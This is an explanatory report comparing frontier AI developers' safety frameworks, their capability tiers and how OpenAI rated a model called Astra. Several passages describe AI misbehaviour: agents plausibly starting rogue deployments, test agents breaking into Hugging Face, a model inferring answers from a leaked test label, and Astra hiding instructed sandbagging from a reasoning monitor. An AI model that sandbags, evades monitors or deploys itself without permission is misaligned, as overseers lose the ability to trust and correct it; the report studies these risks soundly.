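# What AI safety frameworks require when a model crosses a high or a severe capability threshold

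## Capability tiers, safeguards and remaining risk

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model abilities would call for special precautions and what those precautions are. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two in late 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the frameworks deal with catastrophes rather than everyday faults such as wrong answers. The most common dangers they cover are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up everything else. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, puts the scale of these catastrophes at severe harm to many people or tens of billions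 of dollars in economic damage.

Several frameworks sort dangerous abilities into tiers and attach duties to each. A model in the high tier could usually give someone significant help towards a catastrophe. In the severe tier, the danger is great enough for the developer to restrict its own work on the model as well as the release. OpenAI and Meta call these two tiers High and Critical. Google DeepMind's similar-sounding term, Critical Capability Level, means any threshold that triggers its precautions, including some that OpenAI or Meta would place in the high tier.

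### The model, its weights and three stages of exposure

The frameworks apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that governments dropped the word "today's" from an earlier version of this definition so that the frontier would advance as models improved. Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now.

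A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights has the model and can run it on other computers, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring. They can also retrain it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, points out that retraining can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Even perfect refusal training would therefore protect nobody once the weights had leaked, and the developer can't recall a copy.

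A model can do harm at three stages. During development it exists only on the developer's machines, and the main danger is that someone steals it or, in more extreme cases, that it copies itself to outside machines. During internal deployment the developer's staff and automated systems use it, often with access to code and computing power that no customer would get. After external release, people outside the company can use it. A developer that releases the model through its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the service, but it loses these controls if it publishes the weights.

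Internal deployment is the easiest of the three to overlook because outsiders see no release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR was judging what could happen, and the companies could redact private details or leave the exercise silently. Still, its conclusion suggests that a model can be a hazard without being on sale.

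### If a model can do this, then that must be in place

Under these frameworks, if a model has a given ability that testers can look for, its developer must have specific safeguards in place before a given stage. The stage is one of those above, such as further training, use by staff or release.

The Carnegie Endowment primer works through an example of an if-then commitment. It applies if a model can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The primer suggests a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that can't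 meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Since nobody wants to train an expensive model and then delete it, the developer would in practice have to pause when warning signs appeared. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, with the safeguards required once tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

The idea took shape in 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the policy's most notable feature a commitment to pause scaling, or delay releases, whenever the company's ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case a week after Anthropic's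 policy appeared, again with bioweapons as the example. A developer that couldn't stop users from getting weapons help would have to hold the model back, even from its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have to secure the existing model as well as possible and build no more of that kind until its security improved. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework (Beta) in the same period, and Google DeepMind had its own framework by 2024.

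The commitment was attractive partly for political reasons. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two could sign it, and so could people who thought such models would never arrive, because the second group thought it would require little of them beyond some testing. A company's engineers could also use it to work out what to build next, and roughly by when.

The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges several weaknesses in the scheme. Testers can probably never rule out that a model has a given ability, since a better prompt or some extra training may bring it out later. The scheme suits sudden disasters that a company can prevent, but is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. It also depends on someone anticipating the danger. Beyond the primer's points, the safeguard requirements rest on judgements such as "reliably fail" and "very unlikely", which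 are usually made by the company that wants to release the model.

### The promise made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each framework was to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies agreed to develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and "not to develop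 or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep it there.

That last clause covers development as well as release, and it has no exception for competition. The conditions around it are much looser. The agreement was voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and does its own assessments. Companies may also let their approaches "evolve" as long as they publicly explain the change.

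Four more companies have since signed up to the Seoul promise, but METR found only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Nine of the twelve set conditions for calling off a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The promise covered both, but only six frameworks did: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-commissioned review, cited research which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-made content and worst on securing model weights, a safeguard on which the frameworks rely heavily.

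### Capability thresholds, outcome thresholds and residual risk

The Seoul text did not specify what a threshold should measure. Older industries measure risk itself, combining the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

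Nobody can produce numbers like that for a frontier model with any confidence, because there is no long record of accidents to count and the people who might cause harm adapt to defences. Most developers therefore use a capability threshold, which is based on what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a working compromise, but they recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would tolerate and then set the capability thresholds to match. Without that first step, a threshold may be clear but set at the wrong level.

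A model crosses an outcome threshold if, in the form people will get it, it would let someone cause a particular catastrophe that they could not otherwise cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds describes how a developer lists the outcomes it will not accept, writes scenarios that lead to them and tests how far the model helps. Meta is the main example of a developer that uses this approach. It takes account of circumstances that a capability test leaves out, such as who has access and what defences exist outside the model, but the developer has to imagine the right scenarios.

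*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers separate inherent risk, the risk before anyone takes precautions, from residual risk, the risk that remains afterwards.

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to know how much it would help a person with a little laboratory training to make a dangerous pathogen. The company can't test that directly, so it gives 300 volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty. A hundred have only textbooks and a search engine, and two complete the task. Another hundred use Heron with no safeguards, and thirty complete it. The last hundred use the version the company plans to sell, with its safeguards set to treat the task as forbidden. The model refuses such requests, a filter checks every conversation, and the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying.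 The volunteers do their best to get around these safeguards, and four complete the task.

| Version | Volunteers who succeed | Uplift over textbooks and search |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 2 in 100 | none |
| Heron without safeguards | 30 in 100 | 28 percentage points |
| Heron with safeguards | 4 in 100 | 2 percentage points |

Uplift is the extra ability that a model gives someone, here 28 points before safeguards and 2 points after. Heron has crossed any sensible capability threshold, even with safeguards, because the knowledge is still in the weights. The protected version may still fall below an outcome threshold. Whether 2 points is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how many would die if one of them succeeded, and the trial measures neither. The reduction is also fragile, because anyone who steals the weights gets the unprotected 30 percent version, as does every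 customer once someone posts a reliable way around the filter.

Developers tend to use the two kinds of threshold one after the other. According to the Frontier Model Forum, crossing a capability threshold triggers a closer examination, and developers then use a second threshold to judge whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release or further training. The first version of OpenAI's framework allowed release only if the risk after mitigation was "medium" or below, but allowed development to continue at "high", so more remaining risk was acceptable for development than for release.

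The comparison group in the Heron trial deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. As of May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological risks, OpenAI compared a model's help with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. A baseline fixed to one year is consistent but slowly goes out of date. A moving baseline that includes rival models has a worse problem, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Each new model passes because it adds only a little to what the last one offered, but the total danger rises.

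### Why the responses are graduated

If a developer replaced tiers with a single rule to stop when a model becomes dangerous, it would be hard to choose the threshold. A low threshold would stop models like Heron, whose dangers a filter might contain, and the public would lose their benefits. METR expected abilities that help with bioweapons to arrive alongside abilities that help with medical research, and it worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms. A rule that halts a company over false alarms will not last long. If the threshold is high, the model becomes more dangerous over a long period with no added protection, and the rule first applies when the company has the most money at stake and the strongest reason to dispute the test results.

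Governments face much the same problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

There is some evidence that thresholds which look alarming years in advance look ordinary to the people who reach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people or feigns agreement with its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met those conditions or come close, and that companies should pause now as if they had committed to do so. No company had made such a commitment, and the conditions were chosen in hindsight, so the post can't show that a company would break a written promise.

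Graduated responses require a company to do less at each step, but to start sooner. When the evidence of risk is uncertain, a company is more likely to add a filter than to abandon a training run, and it loses much less if the alarm is false. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that tiers can trigger safeguards well before a risk becomes intolerable. The weakness is that people can argue for the milder response at every step, and a company can keep adding safeguards to a model it should have stopped building.

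The responses are of four kinds, and a developer will often use several at once:

- To halt is to stop work on a model, which can mean a single task, one training run or all development.
- To limit access is to restrict who may use the model, for instance to a few staff or to customers whom the developer has vetted.
- To secure is to protect the weights against theft, by outsiders or by the developer's own employees.
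- To mitigate is to reduce the danger of the model in use, through refusal training, filters, monitoring and similar measures, until the residual risk is tolerable.

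## How a model is placed in a tier

A model's tier usually determines which of these responses the developer must make. Developers define the tiers in words and then choose tests to determine whether a particular model meets a definition, and they can make mistakes at either step.

### What separates high from severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) separates the tiers by how new the danger is. A model is High if its abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. It is Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI applies the distinction in three areas. In the cybersecurity row below, an exploit is a working way to turn a software flaw into unauthorised access or control, and a zero-day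 is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, the model builds working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal alone |
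| Biology and chemistry | The model helps a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can run laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have helped in 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, or for several months it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

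In biology, the High and Critical definitions differ in both who the model helps and what they can make with its help. The two cybersecurity definitions are more alike. Both cover automated attacks, and they differ mainly in how well defended the targets are and how many of them the model can break into. OpenAI doesn't say how many targets count as "many" or define "hardened", its word for well defended.

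On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The headline refers to a separate incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, bases its tiers on outcome thresholds and the threat scenarios behind them. In one cyber scenario, attackers use a model to break into an organisation with typical defences, spending much less time or money than they would need without frontier AI. A model is High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any scenario. It is Critical if further work on it could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, for instance because someone steals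 the weights. It is also Critical if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the setting where it plans to use the model.

Meta doesn't say in general terms how much help is substantial, or what makes a model's help unique. It only lists outcomes that nobody can currently bring about without general-purpose AI. "Uniquely enable" may therefore mean that no rival model could give the same help, although the more natural reading is that the attack couldn't happen without the model. On the first reading, a model could stop being Critical when a competitor released a similar one.

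Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for particular risks and has no general severe tier. Each level is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. There is one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattacks, an exploratory one for manipulation and two for AI research. A model reaches the lower research level if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the upper one if it could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The upper research level is close to OpenAI's Critical tier for self-improvement. The cyber level is closer to OpenAI's High tier, since it covers help with high-impact attacks and doesn't require new methods or well-defended targets.

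Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns the same four kinds of weapon, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out the details of its own situation. A model reaches this second level if Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but objects that Google has not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. It also criticises the stealth definition as vague because Google does not say which tests would show that a model meets it.

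Anthropic's earlier policies tied dangerous abilities to AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. The company still uses those levels to describe the safeguards it has in place today, but it found fixed lists too rigid for future models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, instead sets four thresholds, and at each one it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe:

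- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- The model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and those systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
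- The model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds resemble OpenAI's High and Critical tiers for biology. Its sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability that would put a model in OpenAI's top tier might not, by itself, put it over any of Anthropic's thresholds.

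The research threshold shows how hard it is to turn such a definition into a measurement. For now Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, so a developer would have to achieve a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic revised this test in April 2026 and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress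 stays level because other sources of growth are shrinking.

### Meta's cyber test ladder

Most developers publish little about how they use test results to assign tiers. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow these tests with slower "deep dives", such as attacks by experts or laboratory studies, and an internal group then weighs all the evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that the framework omits the details of the tests. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level, but its framework gives no scores for them either.

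Meta is more specific about its two main cyber outcomes, which are cheaper break-ins and the automated discovery of serious flaws in popular software. Its procedure works like a ladder:

1. Meta gives the model simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which it has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge has a single target with minimal defences and takes only a few steps. The model gets no guidance.
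2. If the model scores below 75 percent in every category of challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops there. The score is the model's pass@10, its chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts.
3. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't deploy it in the planned way until harder tests are complete.
4. The harder tests are more realistic. In one kind, the model has to enter a network of several machines with standard defences, gain greater privileges, move between machines and reach a goal. In another, it has to find and exploit serious flaws in a real-world body of code.
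5. The High rating stands if the model succeeds at this level. Meta's examples are completing one corporate-scale network challenge without setting off any alerts, again within ten attempts, and producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

The 75 percent line is lower than it looks. If a model solves a challenge with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so:

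pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

With *p* = 0.13, the chance of failing all ten attempts is 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25, which gives a score of about 75 percent. A model that fails 87 percent of its attempts can therefore reach the line. This calculation assumes all the challenges in a category are equally hard. A model that always solved three-quarters of them and never solved the rest would also score 75 percent, although its success rate per attempt would be nearly six times higher.

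A low cutoff makes sense for a first screen because an attacker can often rerun a model at little cost and needs only one success, while a false alarm leads only to another round of tests and some delay for Meta. Repeated attempts are riskier against a defended network, where a failure may alert the defenders, so the later condition about alerts matters.

A model's tier also depends on how the developer plans to deploy it. Meta tests the base model if it is for internal use, tests it with tools and supporting software if it is for Meta's apps and paid services, and retrains it as part of testing if outsiders will be able to retrain it. The same weights could therefore be rated Moderate when used in a chat app but High when released as a free download.

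One sentence in Meta's cyber testing rules sends models that score *below* the 75 percent line on to the harder tests, which contradicts the surrounding rules and is presumably a drafting mistake. Meta describes the standard for High as "reliable and consistent success", yet its network example requires solving one challenge once in ten attempts. The rules also stop at High, so no cyber test result would make a model Critical. The first test may already be out of date. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test because its models had saturated it, scoring too near the top for it to measure further progress. Leading models probably all go straight on to the harder tests.

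### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical definition in earnest in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 18 August, the company still called the evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It published its firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

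OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tested. ExploitBench is a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code, a description of the flaw and the official fix, and tries to build an exploit. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its choice.

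OpenAI treated that score with caution because the flaws were public. Astra could have learned about them in training and remembered the answers, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw, sketched an attack from memory and succeeded with it. Doing this takes some skill, but the task was meant to measure a different one.

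The company therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent, according to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's launch figures. On the older test, they scored 100 and 78.5 percent. The tests differ in their flaws and perhaps in their scoring, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But Astra still scored more than three times as high as Sol on the new test. Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

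A benchmark that supplies the flaw doesn't fully test the Critical definition, which requires a model to find flaws itself. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra look for and attack flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

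Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reported more mixed results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Some of the difference between Irregular's results and OpenAI's may be due to internet access, which OpenAI's experts gave Astra and Irregular did not.

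Whether this evidence meets the definition depends on how those undefined words are read. Astra clearly found new flaws and exploited them without human direction. It is less clear that it could do so for flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, because it had only a handful of successes in OpenAI's laboratory and Irregular's attempts on the best-defended targets failed. OpenAI doesn't specify which half of the definition Astra met. The rating looks reasonable, but it was a cautious judgement, not the automatic result of a score.

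### Treating a model as over the line

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI tightened controls on Astra although it had not established that the model was Critical. Other developers leave room for the same precaution. Meta keeps a provisional High rating in place until the harder tests are complete, and Google DeepMind's stealth level includes the words "cannot rule out". In October 2024, Anthropic began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, rather than relying on tests specified in advance. In 2025, it activated its ASL-3 protections before confirming that the model needed them.

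Astra's rating in biology is also precautionary. OpenAI compared the model with human experts on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge that a novice would lack. Because Astra refused many questions, the company also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
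| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the adjusted scores, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, are saturated or nearly so. Without them, Astra is above the threshold on one test and below it on the other. OpenAI rated Astra High anyway and noted that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion.

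The case for this approach is that a developer that wrongly treats a model as harmless may release something it can't recall, which is worse than spending money on unneeded safeguards and annoying legitimate users. Developers that wait for proof will also tend to rate models late, because good laboratory studies take longer than the time between model releases.

The drawback of a precautionary High rating is that outsiders can't tell from the rating alone whether the model has the ability or the developer has merely failed to show that it lacks it. If the doubt is never resolved, every later model gets the same rating, and the tier no longer distinguishes between models. A developer that already has High safeguards for biology loses little by applying them to one more model, but a Critical rating restricts its own development work. The developer therefore also has a reason to demand stronger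 evidence at the Critical threshold, where a mistake would do the most damage. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August counts in its favour here, because the company acted on doubt at that threshold.

Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company respond to a warning by updating the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. But it would also make it easy to dismiss a true alarm, and the framework doesn't define what counts as far.

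### The circular route to Meta's Critical tier

Meta intends its tiers to describe how dangerous a model is before safeguards. It usually tests a version without safeguards, assigns a tier and then works out which safeguards the model needs. The deployment route to Critical is an exception. A model qualifies by that route only if its risk "cannot be mitigated", so Meta has to judge how well safeguards would work before it can assign the tier.

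If nobody could complete the task without Heron, the invented model from the pathogen trial, its tier on this route would depend on whether Meta could mitigate the risk. While Heron's filter works, Meta can do so, and Heron is only High. If someone posts a reliable way around the filter and Meta can't repair it, Heron becomes Critical, even though its weights haven't changed. If Meta trusted the filter too much, it would therefore both underestimate the residual risk and put Heron in a tier with looser rules for development and security.

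The condition also conflicts with Meta's rule for deploying Critical models. Meta permits deployment once safeguards have reduced the risk to the moderate level, but a model that meets this condition is Critical because safeguards can't do that. The most charitable reading relies on Meta's phrase "in the proposed deployment context". A model might be too dangerous to release for download but safe enough behind a filtered service, in which case Meta could change the deployment plan and reassess. The tier would then describe a deployment plan, which is an awkward basis for restricting development because anyone who steals the weights gets the same model whatever the plan was.

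The development route has no such condition, so it may cover a model that the deployment route misses. Also, if Meta can't estimate or bound a new kind of catastrophic risk with current methods, it treats that risk as impossible to mitigate and moves the model up a tier.

OpenAI judges a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. It rated Astra Critical for what the model could do, even though it decided the safeguards were good enough for release. Under Meta's deployment route, that judgement about safeguards would have kept Astra out of the Critical tier. Meta could fix this by deleting the condition about safeguards and leaving their strength to its later assessment of residual risk.

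### How tests mislead

Placing a model in the right tier depends on good tests as well as a clear definition. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's ability. Meta's precautions include retraining the model so that it stops refusing requests, giving it suitable software and a generous text budget, and reading the records of its attempts for failures that would be easy to fix.

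Refusals alone can change a result. On the tacit-knowledge test above, Astra's raw score was well below the threshold, but its score rose above it when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Counting them this way gives an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, excludes refused questions from its scores. On its virology test, a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8 percent, between OpenAI's two figures. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse measures capability more directly, and OpenAI did this in several of its tests for the Critical tier in biology.

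Tests can also leak their answers, as the older ExploitBench probably did. In one biology test, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of the model had inferred that only one would, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test. To prevent another form of leakage, Meta keeps some tests away from the teams that train its models, so that they can't tune a model to the tests, even by accident.

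A sound test may still have a badly placed threshold. OpenAI now uses four tests for the Critical tier in biology, in which a model predicts how proteins or viruses will behave. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On a test of whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for the other three with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. The tests also measure the danger only indirectly. A model that can't predict these results probably can't design a new pathogen, but nobody has shown how closely the two abilities are linked.

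The hardest error to detect would come from sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this by telling it to. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 percent on request. OpenAI then told the models to hide this from a monitor that read their written reasoning. The monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

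The experiment measured what Astra can do when instructed, and it provides no evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor caught it about as often as before. Under the framework, developers address sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model would have scored if it had tried. Both are difficult if the developer can't tell that the model is sandbagging.

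Sandbagging can make a model look less capable than it is, but not more capable. OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity is therefore fairly safe from this error, since a model can't fake a working exploit against a current browser. The findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement are more exposed, because they depend on the model having performed as well as it could.

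## What each developer requires at the high and the severe tier

At the high tier, most companies promise to add safeguards before they release the model. Their promises differ far more at the severe tier. Some say they would stop developing the model, others would continue under stronger safeguards, and several have no severe tier. Companies also change their promises. In 2025 Meta said it would stop work on a model it classed as Critical, and in 2026 it replaced that rule with a looser one.

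### Meta's rules of 2025

In version 1.1 of its framework, adopted on 3 February, Meta (2025) set a short instruction for each tier: "Stop development" for Critical, "Do not release" for High and "Release" for Moderate. It also listed who could have access to the model at each tier and what Meta would do about the risk.

A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate that risk in the setting where it planned to use the model. Meta would then stop development and limit access to "a small number of experts". It would also protect the model against hacking and theft, but only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The High tier had no such exception, so the framework, read literally, allowed cost to limit the protection of Meta's most dangerous models but not of those one tier down.

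Under Meta's framework, a model was High if it gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario by greatly improving someone's performance on key tasks, but did not enable them to carry out the whole scenario. Meta would limit access to a core research team and hold back the release while it worked to reduce the risk to the moderate level. Heron, the invented model that raised volunteers' success rate from 2 to 30 in 100, would probably have been High. It helped a great deal, but two volunteers succeeded without it, so its help was not unique.

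A Moderate model gave no significant uplift, and Meta could release it with whatever security and safeguards suited the form of release. Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant" because, it said, the science of testing was not yet good enough to support one. Senior managers made the final assessment.

The Critical tier came with a four-step procedure, which Meta needed because each scenario covered only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. A model might enable that part and still leave an attacker facing some other obstacle, such as getting hold of a restricted material. Meta would therefore pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, and then do the following:

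1. Reduce the risk to the moderate level, as far as possible.
2. Look for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe.
3. If there are such barriers, add new threat scenarios to the framework, rerun the assessments and assign the model to the appropriate tier.
4. If there are none, keep looking for mitigations, and develop the model no further until it has found adequate ones.

Under this procedure, Meta had to stop development based on an initial assessment and then find a reason to restart it. The third step allowed Meta to do so without changing the model or adding a safeguard. Meta could conclude that another barrier stood in the way, write new scenarios that accounted for it, and place the model in a lower tier. That makes sense if the barrier is real, but Meta would be making that judgment while waiting to resume work.

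Meta was inconsistent about which models the procedure covered. In its table, a model was not Critical if Meta could make it safe. In the accompanying text, any model that would uniquely enable a scenario was Critical, and Meta would stop only if it also couldn't mitigate the risk. Meta kept the table's version in 2026, although the text's version avoided a circular definition.

### What Meta changed in 2026

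Meta published version 2 of its framework on 7 April 2026. Its instruction for Critical models is now "Develop with Mitigations", for High models "Deploy with mitigations", and for the rest "Deploy". In the introduction to the 2025 version, Meta wrote that if a model was Critical and it couldn't mitigate the risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in its table. Version 2 keeps that sentence but cuts the words "stop development and".

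Meta also dropped the four-step procedure, which included a pause at the first sign of a problem, and the rules that limited access to a small number of experts or to the core research team. It now calls for "heightened access controls" on the weights at both tiers but doesn't say how many people would still have access. At the Critical tier, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk oversees these controls.

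Both versions require Meta to reduce a model's risk to moderate before releasing it. The new label for the High tier therefore overstates the change, since the 2025 rules already required this reduction for High models, presumably so that Meta could then release them. Both versions also make an exception for what is "commercially practicable", but only for Critical models.

In other respects version 2 is stricter:

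- A model can now be Critical because of what might happen during development. The 2025 definition referred only to the planned deployment, so it had little to offer if a model was dangerous to have in the building.
- Safeguards must be "defined, implemented and validated". In 2025, Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate mitigations, whether or not it had put them in place.
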